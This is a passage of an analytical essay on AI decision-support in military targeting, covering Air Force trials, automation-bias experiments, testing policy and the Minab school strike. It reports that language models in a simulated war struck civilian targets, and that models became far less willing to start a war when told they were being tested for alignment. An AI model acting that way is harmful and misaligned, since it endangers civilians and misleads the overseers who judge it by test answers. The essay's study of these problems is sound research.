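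The tools did best in the third trial, held in Las Vegas that September. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent. The organisers watched for hallucinations and saw none.

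The colonel in charge explained much of this large gap. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), he said the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the human operators often forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The colonel said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

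The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. The organisers simulated the weather by hand, although weather had caused trouble in the previous trial. Neither account describes the winning tool as a language model. The trial does show that software can beat a hurried staff at combining known facts about fuel, range and weapons. It doesn't test whether those facts were right, because the organisers supplied them.

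In May 2026 the Air Force chained three kinds of tool: one to identify what was out there, one to match it with available forces and one to draft the courses of action. A captain who took part said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The analysis was still under way, and the article gives no accuracy figures. Accuracy matters more in a chain because a wrong identification would undermine the matching and the courses of action that depend on it.

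### Drinkall's simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated an air conflict to find out what a model would attack if it had the choice, which these trials don't show. One language model plays all six unnamed nations. In each of the 14 turns, every nation chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, dividing the runs equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

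Fifteen of the actions are strikes. Five hit military targets and five hit dual-use ones, such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful to attack in some circumstances. The remaining five hit a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall used four measures:

- The Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per run.
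- The Dual-use Target Rate is the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per run.
- The Mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value is the average civilian toll expected from a dual-use or civilian strike. Each target has a fixed value based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.
- The Max Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value takes the most harmful such strike in each run and averages these across runs.

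Every model attacked some civilian targets.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the region had little effect on that number. The models accepted more harm as the crisis went on, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

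For scale, players who picked three actions at random each turn would together hit about 42 civilian targets per run. The models avoided such targets most of the time, but the same model, starting from the same crisis, would attack civilians in one run and not in the next.

Drinkall warns that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression because half the options were strikes. The study has no human players for comparison, and it leaves out the uncertain information that real commanders face. All three companies have since released newer models. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.3 all appear in MA-Bench, but Drinkall's percentages do not directly measure their behavior.

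This game also differs greatly from a staff tool. In the game, the model acts as a government and chooses from a menu that labels each target correctly. In a headquarters, the model answers questions for an officer who presumably doesn't want to hit a hospital, and the danger is that a hospital is listed in the file as a barracks. A model with a perfect score on all four measures could still repeat the wrong label. Küsters and Conradie, writing about similar simulations, draw the more modest conclusion, which seems right, that a general-purpose model doesn't automatically become restrained when the stakes are high.

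### Testing before use

General benchmarks resemble the work of a targeting cell even less than Drinkall's game does, because they mostly put fixed questions to a model on its own. If two headquarters use the same model, but one has a current database and an hour for each target while the other has ten-year-old records and a minute, the second will make many more mistakes even though the model's benchmark score is the same. General scores can also mislead about the model itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models with similar scores on other leaderboards differed widely in planning.

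A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included. The sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. But a buyer who sees only a model's test answers could easily think it more cautious than it will be in use.

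*Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 paper by Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, argues that testers have been examining the wrong thing and should test the whole arrangement: the model, its data and interface, the people who use it, the command structure above them and the speed at which they work. It also says governments should have to prove before deployment that the arrangement can operate within the law.

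The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time isn't the same as being more accurate. But they don't say how accurate a system would have to be, and any such threshold would need a comparison with human performance. The Army has made that comparison for computer vision. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2024 evaluations human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent. They want independent centres to run tests of this kind on classified data and repeat them for every new model version.

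The Pentagon's policy is to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of its main operational testing office, and Kane and Chaudhry say the department now relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

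A serious argument for improving tools through use is that designers can't foresee everything users will ask or how messy real data will be. Edge Conditions' *Three Rules for AI Integration*, by a writer who has described an AI agent inside Maven, criticizes the military for trying to build finished systems in isolation and then pushing them onto users. It favors releasing a minimal tool and improving it through use, as Facebook did with photo tagging. The Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality* adds that rivals may field and adapt their systems faster, and recommends controlled experiments on the battlefield. On this view, long testing harms the soldiers and civilians whom a better tool would have protected in the meantime.

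But correcting a tool through use only works if someone finds out that it was wrong. A Facebook user can see at once that a photo has the wrong name on it, but an analyst who never learns that a warehouse contained a clinic has nothing to report to the developer. After a strike, the people in the building who could have corrected the record may be dead. Replacing models quickly, as on Maven this year, makes this problem worse. The Air Force's results also weaken the case for learning in combat. In an exercise, where a bad plan hurt nobody, its developers found the change that would have raised the result from 70 per cent to 90.

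Some positions lie between the two camps. The Carnegie Endowment urges the Pentagon to accept more operational risk but wants testing and oversight "modernized, not eliminated". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and keep a memory from one session to the next. Such agents change with use, even if nobody updates them. They conclude that the evidence can't support a broad claim of safety, but that mature methods could support narrower claims, such as that an agent works within stated limits on a stated mission. Some evidence can only be gathered once a system is in use, so they would give each test result an expiry date and make a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

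## Whether people catch a machine's errors

A false sentence in a model's summary does no harm if the analyst reading it notices the mistake and deletes it. Officials rely on analysts to catch such mistakes when they say that people, not software, choose the targets. Experimental results differ on how often people notice. When an AI gave West Point cadets wrong advice about an aircraft, they followed it about one time in twelve. Online volunteers in a simulated drone war changed their minds two times in three when a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's opinions were random. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the tests, especially whether participants could check the advice.

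### What counts as automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An analyst makes an error of commission if a model describes a building as a barracks and she passes the description on, although a recent photograph in the file shows children in the yard. She makes an error of omission if she expects Maven to flag stale data and treats an unflagged record as current without checking its date.

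Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means discounting advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is as good as a person's. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification in favour of their own.

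A person can also be wrong without either bias. Suppose a tool has labelled similar buildings correctly 98 times in 100, and nothing in the file contradicts its next label. An analyst can reasonably accept that label, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Sometimes an analyst follows a tool because she has orders to. If a headquarters tells its staff to pass on every target above a certain score, the resulting errors come from whoever set that score. Kahn and colleagues interpret Israel's use of Lavender this way. They think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably mistaken, and that the military used the system at confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Their account conflicts with what Israeli officers told journalists. If it is right, training reviewers to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because the rule determined how many wrong names got through.

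An experiment that separates these cases needs a known right answer, some evidence the participant can check, and a comparison with people who either had no machine or had a human adviser instead. Few of the experiments below have all three.

### Cadets and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Each person had ten aircraft to identify, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

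People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least background, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much and people who know more become careful.

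The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled people. Its upper end also represents few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A more informative comparison in the appendix shows that, among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

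In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The headline result is that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI. By either measure, the cadets' error rate was less than half the survey group's.

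The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This figure looks inflated. The advice was correct in about half the trials, so 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the adviser. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Aversion to algorithms would be clearer if people responded less to an algorithm than to a human analyst, but the cadets responded almost equally to both.

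### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closer to the decision to approve an attack than a test of identifying aircraft by wing shape does. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses in targeting, and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

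Yahli Shereshevsky, a lawyer and one of the three researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. He reports no evidence of automation bias, and says that legal scholars have repeated the opposite assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

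This is the best evidence that military personnel don't automatically defer to targeting software, but we can infer less from it about whether they catch the software's errors. A reviewer who approves 60 per cent of the machine's recommendations and 70 per cent of a human officer's is averse to the machine, but may still be approving its bad recommendations and rejecting its good ones.

The caution about collateral damage also depends on someone recognising the civilians, so it does not protect them when the file lists a school as a naval building.

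The setting also matters. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, calls the research an experimental survey, and survey participants have no other targets waiting and no superior asking why they are slow.

### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from two simulated drone missions with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies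 or allies, heard a robot's assessment, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people in the laboratory group reversed their identifications 58 per cent of the time, and those in the online group did so 67 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent on first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. A version that only displayed its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as one with a face and gestures.

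This was probably not automation bias in the strict sense. The symbol was no longer visible, so participants had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's opinion. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following an adviser you believe to be better is reasonable when you are barely more than half sure of your own answer. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as much to a stranger. It does show how easily a confident opinion moves people who can't verify it, and an analyst who reads a summary of 400 unopened reports is in much the same position.

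### Advice that people could check

People also follow bad advice when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to judge whether pictures of invented tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. A fictitious AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one type, in which the colours split 60 to 40. In the third experiment, with 197 participants, the error rate on the mislabelled type was 7 per cent without the AI and 37 per cent with it.

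About 81 per cent of these people said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and many still followed it. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI misjudged 18 per cent of the type of sample it had got wrong, even after it was gone, while people who had never used it misjudged 5 per cent. Analysts who work for months with a tool that misreads one kind of building might therefore keep misreading such buildings after someone corrects the tool, though the experiments were too short to show that.

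The experiment most like reviewing a model's work on documents did not involve military tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse-gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. The table stayed on the screen, so participants could check every figure against it.

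Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors in which the figure was misspelt or two digits were confused, and 77 per cent of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In intelligence work, a wrong grid reference resembles the first type. A summary that leaves out an informant's doubt resembles the last, because every word in it may appear in the source. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it measures how many errors people missed but not how many they missed because of the AI.

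Professional skill gives only limited protection against a machine's errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. For the diagnoses that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time when working alone and 50 per cent of the time when shown the AI's wrong predictions.

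### When the software gives no warning

All of the results so far concern errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to test, because the researcher has to give people the chance to act on something the machine left out. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

The nearest evidence comes from clinicians. For one group, Jabbour and colleagues hid the predictions that were likely to mislead and showed a message saying the model was leaving the decision to the doctor. Participants had to tick a box confirming that they understood this did not mean the patient was healthy. They still failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent when they worked without any AI. Unnecessary treatment stayed at its usual level. The researchers suggest that doctors took the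 missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the diagnoses the AI displayed came to mind more easily.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the miss rate was 13 percentage points higher with the tool than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used one. The researchers treat this as exploratory because the experienced users were also older and more often fully qualified physicians.

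A language model's summary could easily do worse, because the clinicians at least knew which predictions were missing.

### Why the results differ

The type of participant explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments in which people used AI systems that explain their output. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

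The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. However, Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy, and it made no difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, for the most accurate tenth, so the result is weak evidence about people with a real stake. The clinicians are better evidence that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to kill, but not necessarily more accurate. The Israeli personnel hesitated most when the collateral damage was heavy. In the drone simulation, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. This caution protects people whom the reviewer has identified as civilians, but it would also make the reviewer slow to accept a correct warning that a vehicle that looks civilian is carrying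 a missile.

The results depend just as much on what each study measured. Horowitz and Kahn mainly counted how often people changed their answers, the Israeli study compared trust in two sources, and Vicente and Matute counted mistakes on items where the AI was always wrong. The same people could easily show aversion on the second measure and automation bias on the third, if they trust software less than they trust officers but still accept too many of its wrong answers.

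How hard it is to check the machine's answer explains much of the rest. Cadets with a clear picture and a guide to the aircraft's features could answer the question themselves in seconds. The drone volunteers had no way to do so. The emissions workers had all the information they needed, but they did badly when understanding it took thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions.

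### What explanations do

Developers often propose that systems explain their recommendations, and in the Israeli experiments this changed people's trust. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky says more detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers.

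Closing that gap is useful if the software deserves as much trust as the officers. But the reported results don't show that explanations helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. To show that, an experiment would have to find that explanations raise approval of good recommendations more than approval of bad ones. If explanations make every recommendation more persuasive, reviewers will approve more mistaken strikes as well as more sound ones.

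Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users verify the output independently. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

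An explanation is most likely to help people catch a model's errors when it gives them something to check. If a model classifies a building as a probable barracks, a link to the dated satellite photograph lets an analyst discover that the evidence is ten years old, but a fluent paragraph defending the classification only gives her more reasons to agree, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

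### Training, second looks and confidence displays

The West Point result has encouraged hopes for training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further in its headline than the experiment, which did not randomly assign cadets to training or no training. The article also calls the adviser a chatbot, though participants saw only a simple identification. West Point selects its students, and they were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public. The gap in errors remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who would make an error. The cause could be military training in general, something about the people who attend, or the years between the two surveys, since the public took part in 2022.

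Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he still thinks the study shows a way forward. The study gives reason to run a trial that assigns training at random, which would need to include errors of omission.

A force's choice of reviewers may matter as much as how it trains them. About 1,230 of the emissions workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. In a targeting cell, the same pattern would mean fewer wrong strikes and more delay.

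Several proposals would make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. The Army officer who described the triage trap wants analysts to record their own view first. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this in every round, and the drone volunteers still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so people might have switched even more often without the precaution. Vicente and Matute tried a looser version, in which people completed 40 samples alone before the AI began to advise them. These participants still misjudged 37 per cent of the misleading samples, the same rate as people who had started with the AI.

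Holbrook and colleagues cite research on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think reduced excessive trust in the AI. Their examples of such measures are delaying the AI's advice and giving it only on request. It is unknown whether this result carries over to people working through a long list of targets.

People may reject fewer of an AI's errors when rejecting an answer takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues made half their workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68 per cent against 66). A rule that reviewers must justify in writing a decision to refuse a target, but not a decision to approve one, would probably push them towards approval. This gives some support to the proposal that questioning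 a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

Another option is to hide unreliable advice. This raised the clinicians' accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent, recovering less than half of the drop from the 62 per cent they achieved alone. Even this result overstates how well the method would work in a headquarters, because Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A military tool would have to estimate which of its own answers were wrong.

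The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the label was no guide to whether the advice was correct. Trusting the label would be sensible outside the experiment, where tested systems usually are more accurate. The label also differed from a confidence display in a targeting tool, which would score each answer rather than describe the adviser as a whole. The clinicians did see a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and wrong scores still misled them. A display can help only if its scores are accurate, which a reviewer cannot tell from the screen.

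### Written analysis at wartime speed

Language models in a headquarters now write fluent analysis for people who may have to handle hundreds of targets a day. None of these studies tested that use. The table compares the experiments that report enough detail.

| Study | Judgments per person | Share of advice that was wrong | Form of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | 10 | About half | Friend or enemy |
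| Holbrook and colleagues | 12 | About half | Enemy or civilian |
| Beck and colleagues | 10 | 4 or 7 in 10 | A single figure |
| Vicente and Matute | 60 to 85 | A sixth to a quarter | Positive or negative |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 9 | At least one error in half the cases with AI | Scores for three diagnoses |

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a military would presumably tolerate. A more reliable tool may make people worse at catching errors, because they stop looking for mistakes they seldom find. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

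A more accurate model can still be worth having even if reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and reviewers catch six of those errors, leaving four. If a better model is wrong about two and reviewers catch neither, only two remain. But human review contributed nothing in the second case, and an official who cites it as a safeguard is mistaken.

Time pressure is likely to make people miss more errors. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. The workers in their own study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, close to the 45 seconds per target that one officer averaged with Maven. At that pace, the workers missed more than two-thirds of the errors that took some understanding to find. They had only ten tables to check, while the officer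 would have had 80 targets in the first hour.

There is even less evidence on the effect of fluent prose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which a chatbot helped people write and shifted both the opinions in their text and the opinions they held towards its suggestions. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a well-written summary makes a false fact harder to notice.

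The experiments also tested people one at a time, but several officers share the checking of a real target. A second reviewer might catch what the first missed, or might assume that the first had already checked it carefully. A military could test this by planting errors in model-written target files during an exercise and counting how many reach the commander.

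## How an analytical error becomes a strike

Before a strike, an analyst enters a building in a target database, colleagues review the entry, planners add it to a list and a commander approves the list. Few wrong entries would survive if each of them examined the building afresh, but most of them rely on what someone else has already written about it. A mistake can therefore get through several stages without anyone being especially careless.

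Analytical errors led to mistaken strikes long before militaries had language models. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the newsletter writer dolos, compares the Minab strike with the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. TRT World's *US intelligence failures or systemic negligence?* describes an earlier mistaken strike in which the CIA supplied coordinates from outdated maps and several rounds of verification failed to identify the building.

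### How a wrong entry spreads

In the invented example used earlier, a militia leases a warehouse beside the harbour in 2019 and leaves two years later. An analyst correctly records it as a militia depot in 2019. In 2022 a colleague uses the database to compile a list of depots in the province, and in 2024 a planner copies that list into a war plan. The plan is dated 2024, although its only evidence about the warehouse is the 2019 lease. A language model may cite the plan in 2026, and the reader will think the information is two years old when it is seven. Routine reviews can make this worse, because a reviewer who renews the entry without new evidence updates the date of the last review but not the date of the last observation.

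Several reports can also rest on one source. Suppose an informant tells an allied intelligence service that there is fuel in the warehouse. The service sends a report to a US agency, which writes its own report. Someone leaks the agency's report, and a newspaper publishes a story. An analyst who searches for the warehouse finds three documents that agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. A summary that begins "several reports indicate" makes the claim look better supported than it is, because all three documents repeat what one informant said. A language model can detect the problem only if the documents identify their sources, and agencies often disguise the identities of sources to protect them.

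Doubt tends to disappear when one office hands its work to another, because the office passes on its conclusion without the reasons. Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure of each of three judgments: that the militia used the warehouse, that the militia is still there, and that no civilians live upstairs. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But if three offices each make one of the judgments and pass on a plain "yes", the commander receives three confirmations and no sign that there is almost an even chance that at least one is wrong.

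An early judgment can also persist after it has been corrected, as one did in the White House after the Minab strike. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the CIA first told President Trump it did not believe the missile was American, because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk cruise missile. Within 24 hours, the agency had learned from videos taken from other angles that it was wrong. By then Trump had decided that Iran was responsible, and he went on to tell reporters so. It isn't clear when anyone briefed him on the correction.

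Finally, extra reviewers add little protection against error if they all read the same summary. If a model leaves out a clinic on the ground floor of a warehouse, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all approve the target without knowing the clinic is there. Language models could speed up each of these processes, since some of Maven's tools let a model write its output back into the database, where the next summary may draw on it.

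An error can lead to a strike without first being recorded in a file. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound when Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

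No language model was involved in that attack. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The error was concluding that the people inside were a threat, since the detection contained no information about that.

### What a second reviewer adds

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the reviewers can see. Suppose a headquarters has N targets and a share e of them are wrong. For a share s of the wrong ones, nothing in the shared record contradicts the entry, so nobody can recognise the error by reading it. Two reviewers work independently, and each catches a share c of the errors that are visible. A visible error has a chance of 1 − c of getting past one reviewer and (1 − c)² of getting past both, while a hidden error gets past everyone. The expected number of errors left is

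N·e·[s + (1 − s)(1 − c)²]

If 2 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, the two reviewers start with 20 errors. If all 20 are visible and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the visible errors, 0.8 errors remain. If half are hidden, 10.4 remain. The table also shows intermediate values and the effect of a third, equally good reviewer.

| Share of errors hidden from reviewers | Errors left after two reviewers | Errors left after three reviewers |
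|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 10.1 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Iran or any other campaign. In this example, when half the errors are hidden, a third reviewer would barely reduce the total, while a new photograph or a call to someone who knows the town could halve it.

The calculation also rests on optimistic assumptions about the reviewers. If the second reviewer misses exactly the errors that the first missed, four errors remain instead of 0.8, even when all of them are fully visible. The assumed detection rate of 80 per cent is about the rate at which people in the experiment on company emissions caught misspelt figures. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that took some understanding to spot, and at that rate two independent reviewers would miss 9.5 of 20 fully visible errors.

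Reviewers also have limited time. As another illustration, suppose 20 people share the 1,000 targets during one 12-hour shift. Without breaks, they have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people have to review each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. The same 20 people would have 4.8 hours per target if they began 20 days earlier, but the extra time reduces the hidden errors only if they spend it looking for evidence outside the record.

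### The school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name, which serve families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the naval base next door, and others came from the surrounding area.

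PolitiFact, citing a New York Times review of satellite images, reports that the school building was still part of the base in 2013 and that a partition separated it from the base by 2016. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also easy to find without satellite images. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of public material about it, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in a search of Iranian business listings. The military label was therefore probably correct when an analyst first entered it, and became wrong when the building changed use.

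According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, in 2019 at least one American analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The building then came up for review several more times, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a lawful target. In the formula's terms, the analyst's note made a hidden error visible, but only to people who used the same tool.

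The target database, MIDB, has well-known weaknesses. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing it with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

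It isn't publicly known whether the analyst also told a colleague or a superior, or whether any rule required it. Kaine asked the Pentagon what procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards.

The age of the imagery is less clear than most accounts suggest. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the pictures were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when a clear picture would already have shown the fence and the playground. If so, either someone studied the picture and missed the change, or people trusted the label and didn't study the picture. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, spoke of data that might be more than a decade old. Data that old could predate the partition, in which case reviewers could not have seen the change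 in it.

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command "target coding" that identified the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Gizmodo, citing the Times, adds that investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had passed between the agency and Central Command.

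Early reports disagreed about what the planners thought the building was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one person said the building was on the approved list as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, and did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or someone had confused the two buildings. Later reports have mostly agreed on the outdated naval label. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

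### Warnings before the strike

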